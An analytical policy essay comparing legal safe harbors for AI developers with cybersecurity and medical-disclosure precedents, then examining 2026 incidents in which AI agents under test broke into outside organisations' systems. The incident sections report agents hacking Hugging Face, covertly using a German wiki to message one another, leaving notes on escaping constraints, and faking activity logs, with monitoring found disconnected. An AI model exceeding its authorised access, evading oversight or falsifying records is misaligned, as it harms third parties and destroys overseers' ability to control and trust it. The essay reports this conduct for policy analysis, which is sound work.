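Safe harbors vary in strength. Immunity defeats a claim outright. An affirmative defense can also defeat it, but the company must raise the defense and prove that it met the conditions. A rebuttable presumption is weaker, because the court assumes the company took reasonable care only until the injured person proves otherwise. Some laws allow the claim but rule out certain remedies, such as punitive damages. People can still sue a protected company, which may have to pay lawyers to show that it qualifies.

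Whoever drafts a safe harbor must decide what a company has to publish or do, who verifies it, which legal claims the safe harbor bars, and what misconduct forfeits the protection. These choices depend on one another. For example, broad protection is easier to defend if an outsider has confirmed that the company took demanding precautions than if the company only posted a document on its website.

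### The cybersecurity laws

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, covers lawsuits in which people whose records leaked in a data breach argue that the company's security was inadequate. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company has an affirmative defence to such claims in tort (the law of wrongful injury, including negligence) if it had a written security programme and complied with it. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 standards. When a framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme. Small companies can have simpler programmes than large ones.

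Nobody has to certify the programme in advance. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* warns that companies may struggle to prove they conform to the frameworks, since many are general and tend to lack a formal certification process. It adds that the defence does not cover claims for breach of contract or for violating a statute.

Ohio's law rewards a company for running a security programme, whereas the best-known AI proposals mainly reward it for publishing documents. Ohio does not require the company to publish anything.

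Other states changed one or more of Ohio's terms. Utah's 2021 law covers any state-law claim that a company lacked reasonable security, not only tort claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026). It lets companies design their own reasonable programme, as Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) explains, but it withholds protection from a company that had actual notice of a threat and did nothing. A similar exclusion in an AI law would matter a great deal, because a vendor's own red-teaming often gives it actual notice of threats.

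Connecticut, also in 2021, blocked only punitive damages, and still allows them in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so victims can recover their losses. Texas adopted a comparable limit in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls the Texas law the weakest of these laws.

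Iowa followed Ohio's model in 2023 but added a spending test. A company must spend at least as much on its security programme as its most recent estimate of its maximum probable loss. In Quinn Emanuel's example, a company that expects to lose $5 million in a breach must spend at least $5 million. The firm doubts that many companies will find such a law useful.

Tennessee's 2024 law bars class actions over a cybersecurity event unless the company's gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused it. Companies need no security programme to qualify and give nothing else in exchange. People can still sue individually, but few would hire a lawyer over one leaked record. Quinn Emanuel considers this probably the most protective law in the country. In the same year, the governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe harbor bills.

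Little is known about whether these laws work. Eight years after Ohio's defence took effect, there appears to be no published ruling in which a court applied it, and no good evidence on whether it made companies more secure. Ohio's legislature expected fewer lawsuits and quicker dismissals. The lack of rulings might mean the law discouraged people from suing, but companies may also have settled before a judge considered the defence, or plaintiffs' lawyers may have relied on contract claims instead. National breach counts don't show whether the law worked either. They rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, but many of the companies involved operate in several states, so it is hard to compare those the law affected with those it did not.

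### The RISE Act

Senator Lummis's RISE Act covers only professional use. A hospital's diagnostic tool could qualify when a doctor uses it, but a chatbot that a teenager uses at home could not. Her office quotes her as saying the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI".

The developer would have to publish much more than most vendors do now. Its model card must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, so the standard would rise if competitors improved theirs. The bill requires a "model specification", which includes the hidden instructions a model receives before a user's question, any constitution used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers. The developer can redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and must justify each redaction in writing. It must give professionals clear documentation of known failures.

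A vendor loses the protection if it acts recklessly or commits wilful misconduct. It also loses the protection if the harm results from its failure to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a material new failure. No agency would check the documents beforehand, so a court would presumably have to decide, after someone was hurt, whether a model card had been as rigorous as comparable ones.

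The bill defines an "error" to include a product's failure to do something it "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of". The U.S. Senate text's exclusion for fraud and knowing misrepresentation might therefore not apply to a developer that carelessly overstated what its product could do.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill, according to VentureBeat (2025). But he worried that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. The first problem affects any voluntary exchange, because companies with more to hide have more reason to decline. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee in June 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by its intended start date of 1 December 2025.

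### Texas's defence for problems found by testing

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 2026, forbids a few harmful uses of AI, such as developing a system intended to encourage self-harm. It gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* lists the accepted ways of discovering one: feedback, testing such as red-teaming, following state agencies' guidelines, or a risk review. A company that relies on its own review must also substantially comply with a recognised risk-management framework.

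If a red team finds a violation, the law lets the company use the finding as a defence. This addresses the worry that testing produces evidence against the company that did it. The company does not have to tell the public about the finding, so the law encourages testing but not public disclosure.

However, the defence protects companies from very little. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* explains that only the state's Attorney General and a few licensing agencies with limited powers can enforce TRAIGA, and that individuals have no right to sue under it. An injured user would sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, where the defence does not apply. Several of TRAIGA's bans also depend on intent, and a red team is much more likely to find an accidental flaw than evidence of what its company intended.

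Companies can also avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation. The Attorney General must give notice before suing and allow 60 days for the cure, which includes documenting it and changing internal policies to prevent further violations. Driscoll (2026) reports in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* that the state had sued nobody and collected no penalties under the law by early June 2026. It is therefore too early to know how a court would interpret the red-teaming defence.

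### Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have given AI developers the broadest protection of these measures, but only for "critical harms". The bill defines a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either because someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model itself did something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

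The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing. To qualify for protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer also had to follow its protocol before releasing the model, a condition that many press accounts left out.

The developer still wrote the protocol, and no outsider had to check it. The developer had to summarise its tests, its danger thresholds and the "potential actions" it "may take" if a model reached one, but it could redact trade secrets and proprietary information. The protocol also had to describe how the developer would monitor a model after release, but the duty to follow the protocol seems to have ended at release. A developer that then neglected its monitoring could have kept its protection unless the neglect was reckless.

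A developer also did not need new documents for a model if it expected no material difference from one it had already evaluated. It could instead qualify by accepting the EU's code-of-practice requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, provided it had a similar protocol. Another clause treated compliance with a similar law in another state as compliance with the Illinois act. A developer that already followed California's SB 53 might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois without publishing anything new.

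PPC Land (2026) reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for SB 3444 in April 2026, and that a spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this". Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which, according to Munis, would require public safety plans and make developers liable when their models seriously harm children. Senator Bill Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444, soon told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers.

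In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated national approach, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints the report from the news site Transformer. Her explanation is hard to accept in full, because SB 3444 required developers to publish only if they wanted the protection, so little of the bill would remain without the safe harbor.

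OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead, which became law in July and offers no such immunity. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May without voting on it.

| | Ohio's Data Protection Act | RISE Act (proposed) | TRAIGA | SB 3444 (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company must publish or do** | Follow a written security programme; no publication | Publish a model card and specification; document known failures; keep them current | Discover the violation through feedback, testing, state guidelines or a risk review; no publication | Publish a safety protocol and follow it until release; publish a transparency report |
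| **Who verifies** | A court, after a breach | A court, after an error | The Attorney General or a court | A court, after a catastrophe |
| **Which claims it bars** | Tort claims over inadequate data security | Civil claims over errors in professional use | State action under TRAIGA | Claims over critical harms |
| **What forfeits protection** | Not following the programme, or not keeping up with the framework | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm | Not discovering the violation in an accepted way | Intentional or reckless harm, or not following the protocol before release |

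### The case for the exchange, and the replies

Cyber insurance offers some evidence that liability discourages candour. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, reports that after a cyberattack, insurers and the companies they cover sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury the investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Other companies then cannot learn from the failure. The paper predicts the same will happen in AI.

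Offering legal protection can also encourage companies to join a voluntary oversight system. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who submit to private oversight receive protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. They would still be liable under statutes such as consumer-protection and civil-rights law. The paper describes full protection as the ideal incentive to join but also offers weaker versions, including one in which full protection covers only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. SB 3444 would have done the reverse, keeping ordinary liability when fewer than 100 people were injured but making immunity possible when the number reached 100.

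Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to SB 3444's standard of fault, which would have required victims to prove intent or recklessness. She expects that to be very hard when an AI system is involved. She told Munis that companies are typically liable for harm from highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. A company that uses explosives, for example, generally pays for the damage even if it was careful.

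Gabriel Weil's objection applies even to safe harbors with much stricter conditions. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) discusses an earlier bill that made developers liable only if they failed to take the precautions it set out. He argues that no legislature can write an adequate list of precautions, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Developers that must pay for whatever harm they cause will look for precautions nobody has thought of yet, instead of just checking which listed ones they have to take. Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful.

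Weil accepts that strict liability has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway, a worse one costs it nothing extra. He proposes compulsory insurance and large punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI also favours compulsory insurance, since it would push insurers to work out what the risks are.

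The nuclear industry shows that limited liability can coexist with strict safety rules. Its operators are liable regardless of intent, and they contribute to shared insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Weil told Politico that the comparison with AI fails because scientists know reasonably well which rules prevent nuclear disasters. He said that protecting AI companies from the largest losses without equivalent rules would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

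Legal protection can draw objections even when it requires an outside check. In comments quoted in NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), The Future Society, a nonprofit, warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit to escape liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also opposes blanket immunity in return for certification, though it raises the concern that companies may bury findings. It favors mandatory disclosure, clearer rules on who is liable, and anonymous incident reports to a government database.

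### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a vendor is considering one more safety measure, which costs $2 million a year. Without it, there is a 4 percent chance each year of an accident that does $200 million of harm to other people. With it, the chance is 1 percent. The measure reduces expected harm from $8 million a year to $2 million, so it prevents $6 million of expected harm for $2 million.

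Under ordinary negligence law, assume victims win half the time if the vendor skipped the measure. The vendor's expected liability is then 4% × $200 million × ½, or $4 million a year. Courts also make mistakes, so assume victims win a quarter of the time even if the vendor took the measure. Its expected liability is then 1% × $200 million × ¼, or $0.5 million. The measure saves the vendor $3.5 million in liability and costs $2 million, so the vendor adopts it and gains $1.5 million.

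If the vendor gets immunity for publishing a safety document, its liability is zero whether or not it takes the measure, so taking the measure only costs it $2 million. The vendor can publish an honest document, skip the measure and leave other people with the extra $6 million of expected harm.

Under the third rule, the vendor gets immunity only if an outside assessor confirms that it took the measure. The assessment costs $0.3 million a year. If the vendor skips the measure, it still faces $4 million in expected liability. If it takes the measure and passes, it pays $2.3 million, including the assessment, and owes nothing after an accident. Taking the measure therefore saves it $1.7 million, slightly more than under ordinary negligence, because a court can no longer mistakenly hold a careful vendor liable.

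| $ million per year (invented) | Liability without the measure | Liability with the measure | Cost of measure and check | Vendor's gain from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary negligence** | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | **+1.5** |
| **Immunity for publishing** | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | **−2.0** |
| **Immunity for verified compliance** | 4.0 | 0 | 2.3 | **+1.7** |

An exception for recklessness, like the ones in SB 3444 and the RISE Act, helps only if victims can often prove recklessness. If they could prove it in one case in ten, a vendor that published but skipped the measure would face $0.8 million in expected liability, still much less than the measure costs.

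The third rule has the weakness that Weil describes. The vendor's engineers might invent a second measure that costs $1 million and reduces the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. It would prevent $1.6 million of expected harm, but it is too new to be on the assessor's list, so a vendor with verified immunity gains nothing by adopting it. Negligence law does only a little better. If victims still win a quarter of the time, the vendor saves $0.4 million, which is less than the measure costs. Under strict liability, the vendor saves the full $1.6 million and adopts the measure.

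### When paying for publication makes systems less safe

Immunity in exchange for publishing does the most harm when fear of lawsuits is the vendor's main reason to take a precaution. Vendors have other reasons, since an accident might drive away customers or lead regulators to withdraw a product. The example leaves out those losses. The first measure makes an accident 3 percentage points less likely, so it would pay for itself even with complete immunity if an accident would cost the vendor more than about $67 million.

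Immunity also does less damage where lawsuits pose little threat. In the example, a vendor under ordinary negligence law would skip the first measure if victims of a careless vendor won less than about 31 percent of the time. Immunity would not change that decision, but it would still deprive some victims of compensation. Victims might well win that rarely if the vendor kept its tests secret. Published tests could help them win more often and so give the vendor a reason to take the measure, but not if the law granted immunity in exchange for publishing.

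*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. These companies can receive lower penalties or immunity, except in serious or bad-faith cases. Disclosure alone would not protect a vendor from liability under such a rule, because the vendor must also fix the problem.

Legislatures can also require disclosure without offering immunity, as California, New York and Illinois have done for the largest developers. SB 3444 would have given those developers immunity in exchange for documents much like the ones these laws require. The RISE Act, by contrast, would require a developer to publish the model's hidden instructions and the developer's guidance to human raters, neither of which these laws require.

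## What followed when vendors disclosed incidents

The case for a safe harbor depends on the assumption that vendors get into trouble for disclosing incidents. Three disclosures in 2026 tested that assumption. Between 21 July and 5 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each acknowledged that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The companies came forward in different circumstances, and officials did not treat them alike.

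### July to December 2026

Hugging Face, the first known victim, discovered the attack on its own. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent system but could not say whose model had powered it. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI staff found clues in their own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, Reuters' sources said. The two companies first spoke on or around 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI.

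On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published its account, saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post. A spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were. Both versions can be true if OpenAI's staff searched the logs because they had read about the attack. In August OpenAI confirmed in a technical report that it had learned of the breach only a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

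OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, but only after the news site The Information had reported, citing unnamed sources, that a Meta model had hacked another company, according to *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, a Reuters story published in Shepparton News.

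State officials pursued OpenAI first. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of documents and to stop the kind of test that had led to the hack. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena and an investigation into whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

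California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation. He had helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 and had signed a binding agreement that required, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This comes from a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement may give Bonta more specific requirements to enforce than a general consumer law would.

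On 29 September a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It seeks no damages but wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. The complaint relies on California's anti-hacking law. It also cites AB 316, a state law that prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Public Citizen filed a broader suit against five AI companies in November.

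The AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

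On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, four and a half months after OpenAI's first post, no fine or judgment had been reported against any of the three companies over these incidents.

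Two older OpenAI incidents that the company had not announced also became public in September. In one, its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. In the other, they had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry.

| Incident | Who found it | How the public learned | Reported official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: Hugging Face, July** | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's post, then OpenAI's | Letter from 15 states, Alabama subpoena, California investigation, EU request |
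| **Anthropic: three organisations, from April** | Anthropic | Anthropic's post | EU request |
| **Meta: one organisation** | Not public | A news report, then Meta's confirmation | Senate letter |
| **OpenAI: German wiki, spring** | Outside researchers | Researchers and reporters, then OpenAI's confirmation | Contact with the EU AI Office |
| **OpenAI: RubyGems, May** | Outside researchers | Researchers' account | Contact with the EU AI Office |

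### Trouble from the hack and trouble from the post

Much of the trouble that followed OpenAI's post would probably have come later even if the company had kept quiet. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, hired forensic specialists and gone to law enforcement. It lacked only the attacker's name, which OpenAI supplied. Investigators might have traced the attack anyway, since the agents had used several outside services.

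The post did make the attorneys general's work easier. Their letter quotes OpenAI's statement that it ran the test "without production classifiers", the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking. Three of the eleven categories of documents repeat phrases from the post. One of these covers cases in which OpenAI's models had used exposed login details to get into accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI had disclosed those cases itself in an update on 28 July, and this clearly widened the inquiry, since some of them had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

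The letter's most damaging passages, however, come from leaks rather than from OpenAI. Reuters' sources revealed that the company had taken days to notice the attack. They also said that an agent had earlier left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been found disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether those episodes were linked to the hack, but the attorneys general cited them as evidence that OpenAI had been on notice of the risk.

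OpenAI had mentioned none of this in its July account. Thirteen days after that account, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency". The accusation is unfair, because OpenAI had published the basic facts and updated them twice. But its account was partial, which left reporters to supply the worst parts, and OpenAI got little credit for what it had disclosed.

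Anthropic's case is a better test, because its legal exposure came almost entirely from the disclosure. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In the most serious incident, a model had accessed a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. If Anthropic had not searched its records and disclosed what it found, the victims might never have known.

The fifteen attorneys general wrote only to OpenAI, four days after Anthropic's announcement, and their letter did not mention Anthropic. That suggests they were reacting to the seriousness of the Hugging Face hack, though they may have drafted the letter before Anthropic's news came out. European officials seem to have distinguished less between the two companies, since the Commission is reportedly preparing cases against both.

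Meta's experience is harder to interpret. The company blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside company running the test, which had also run the Anthropic tests that went wrong. Two days later, Meta received a Senate letter, which the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published. Bloomberg's report of formal EU cases doesn't name Meta, but EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so Meta may have received one too. If the two companies that came forward faced investigation and Meta, which confirmed a leak, did not, that could discourage candour.

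Three companies are too few to settle the question, and their incidents differed in severity and in how they became public. So far, officials seem to respond mainly to what happened, then use whatever the company has published to ask more precise questions, as they did with OpenAI.

### What the companies had to report

California officials have confirmed that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, Mission Local reports. The law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

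That exclusion may not apply. It is part of SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers and covers only tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill. More than two weeks after Snow's testimony, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A regulator could argue that the test was not designed to provoke this deception, but would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk that the clause requires. At the hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

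The EU's duty to report "serious incidents" is broader but vaguer. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the duty applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was a research model it had never released. The Act also exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers a test like this one.

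OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. It filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

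Agents produced about 18,000 posts on a German wiki over two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but according to The Next Web, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew weeks earlier. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report but declined to say when.

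OpenAI was thus quickest to speak about the incident that another company had already reported to the FBI. It was slower to speak about incidents that had attracted no attention, and did so only after outsiders had. The first incident, the Hugging Face hack, was also by far the most serious of the three, so the difference may reflect severity rather than the likelihood of exposure. But this order is what one would expect from a company that discloses when it thinks others will find out.

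### Why investigators stop writing reports

Nobody can count the AI incidents that companies have kept quiet. Cybersecurity has a longer record, with good evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what companies write down and whom they tell.

American law protects two kinds of material from the other side in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product rule covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. After a data breach, a company needs technical experts to find out what happened. If its lawyers hire them, the company can argue that the findings are protected.

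In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers now direct much of the response to a breach, largely because they can promise confidentiality. Lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, since the recommendations read like a list of things the company should have done earlier. They also limit which company staff can see the findings, and often refuse to share written findings with insurers, regulators or the police in case doing so waives legal privilege. Increasingly, they tell investigators not to write a final report.

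A dispute over Capital One helps explain that last step. In 2019 a hacker obtained data on about 106 million of the bank's customers and applicants. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, for help with breaches. After the attack, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do much the same work but report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

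In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the incident report, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. The test was whether the bank would have commissioned a substantially similar report even without the prospect of litigation. The court found that it would have, given the earlier contract. Capital One had also shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant, which made the report look like an ordinary business document.

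The ruling makes sense as a matter of evidence law, because a company shouldn't be able to hide an ordinary business record by routing it through a law firm. But it penalised Capital One for preparing for a breach and for telling its staff and regulators what had gone wrong, both of which are useful. A lawyer who reads the decision will advise the next client to wait until after a breach to hire an investigator it hasn't used before, share the findings with only a few people, and perhaps receive them by phone.

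Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose keeping the materials of a breach investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, and requiring the company in return to disclose specified forensic facts. Injured customers would get those facts but not the investigators' frank opinions about who was at fault. The interviews cannot show how many breaches became worse because of legal caution, and people who dislike lawyers' control of investigations may have been more willing to talk about it.

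The outside review of the Hugging Face hack was similar in some ways. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Mission Local reports that the two groups had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. A negligence lawyer would want to read about those subjects most. OpenAI might have set the limits for reasons other than legal risk, such as security or speed, and it published far more than most breached companies do.

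### Attacks that companies withheld

In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared attacks that listed American companies had disclosed themselves with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. In the month the news came out, share prices fell by about 0.7 percent at companies that had disclosed the attack and by about 3.6 percent at companies that had withheld it.

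Amir, Levi and Livne interpret the difference of 2.9 percentage points mainly as a sign that managers withhold the worse attacks, which would have hurt the share price more whenever they came out, rather than as a penalty for getting caught. They estimate that managers disclose when investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that an attack has happened. In their model, managers don't disclose a serious attack that nobody suspects.

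The study unavoidably omits withheld attacks that no one ever exposed, and these might be milder or better hidden than the ones it includes. It also measures investors' reactions rather than lawsuits, so it shows that companies conceal bad news but not how much they do so out of fear of liability. A safe harbor from liability would not help a manager who withholds news of an attack out of worry about the share price.

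### Hospitals that admitted mistakes

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from medicine. For decades, lawyers told doctors to say as little as possible after an error. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System instead began to look actively for errors, tell patients when its care had been at fault, apologise and offer compensation. When it believed the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary.

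In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Allen Kachalia and colleagues used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare the years before and after the programme. They counted claims per 100,000 patient encounters to adjust for how busy the hospitals were.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **New claims per month, per 100,000 encounters** | 7.03 | 4.52 |
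| **Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 encounters** | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| **Median time to resolve a claim** | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

New claims fell by 36 percent and lawsuits by 65 percent. Monthly liability costs, adjusted in the same way, fell by about 59 percent. At the least, the hospitals disclosed their mistakes to patients without the surge in lawsuits that lawyers had feared.

The study cannot show that disclosure caused the fall. It had no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan in the later years anyway. The programme also combined disclosure with an apology, money and an effort to prevent repeats, so the effect of disclosure alone is unknown. Michigan's circumstances also favoured the programme. The health system employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could make an offer quickly and keep the savings. State law required patients to give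 about six months' notice before suing, which left time to talk. Richard Boothman, who ran the programme, co-wrote the study.

In a later and better-designed study, Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that did not. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal costs, most other measures did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of them. These results make the Michigan figures look optimistic as a forecast, but they support the more modest conclusion that a hospital can admit errors without paying more for them.

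David Studdert and colleagues predicted in 2007 that disclosure would probably increase claims. They reasoned that most patients injured by careless treatment never sue, often because they don't know an error caused their injury. Disclosure might dissuade some patients who would have sued, but it would also alert a much larger group who otherwise would not have. The hospital results count against this prediction, at least where the hospital offers compensation when it discloses the error.

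Anthropic's victims resemble the patients in Studdert's argument, since they learned of their injury only from the party that caused it. Hugging Face is more like a patient who wakes up and knows something went wrong. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in OpenAI's post, and Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's suit. OpenAI's good relations with Hugging Face did not prevent a suit by people the hack had not injured. When a Michigan patient accepts an apology and a payment, that usually ends the matter, but an AI vendor that satisfies its victim still has to deal with attorneys general, advocacy groups and the European Commission.

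Michigan's hospitals also disclosed errors to patients privately. An AI company could likewise notify a victim without telling the public, which would remove much of what it stands to lose by disclosing. But other vendors would then learn nothing from the incident. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had publicly announced one.

### The vendor's calculation

A vendor that has discovered an incident can weigh the two courses with a simple comparison. Let D be the cost of disclosing it, including investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. Let p be the chance that someone else will expose it if the vendor says nothing. Let F be the cost if that happens, which includes most of D plus the extra penalties and distrust that come from having hidden it. On money alone, the vendor should disclose if

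**D < p × F**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor would lose $30 million by disclosing an incident and $90 million if someone else exposed it. Disclosure is then cheaper whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. If the victim has already gone to the FBI, that chance might be 90 percent, so silence would have an expected cost of $81 million, $51 million more than disclosure. If the victims have noticed nothing, the chance might be 10 percent, so silence would have an expected cost of $9 million, $21 million less than disclosure.

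The formula counts a victim's losses only if the vendor ends up bearing them as part of F. A company that doesn't know someone has its passwords can't protect itself by changing them. The cases in which a vendor gains by staying silent are therefore often those in which the victim most needs to be told.

OpenAI's July post fits the first case. Anthropic's post looks like the second, but the company disclosed anyway. It may have thought it owed the victims the truth, or that a company with a reputation for safety had more to lose from concealment. The chance of exposure may also have been higher than it seemed. Reporters were looking for similar incidents after OpenAI's announcement, and an outside testing company was involved. The Information learned of Meta's incident within a week of Anthropic's post.

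Lawmakers can change each term in the comparison. They can raise F by penalizing failure to report. In the example, disclosure would be cheaper for a vendor with a 10 percent chance of exposure only if F exceeded $300 million. The $1 million maximum for a first violation under the state frontier laws would hardly matter. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would add $300 million for a vendor with $10 billion in annual revenue, enough to make disclosure cheaper if the vendor expected the full fine.

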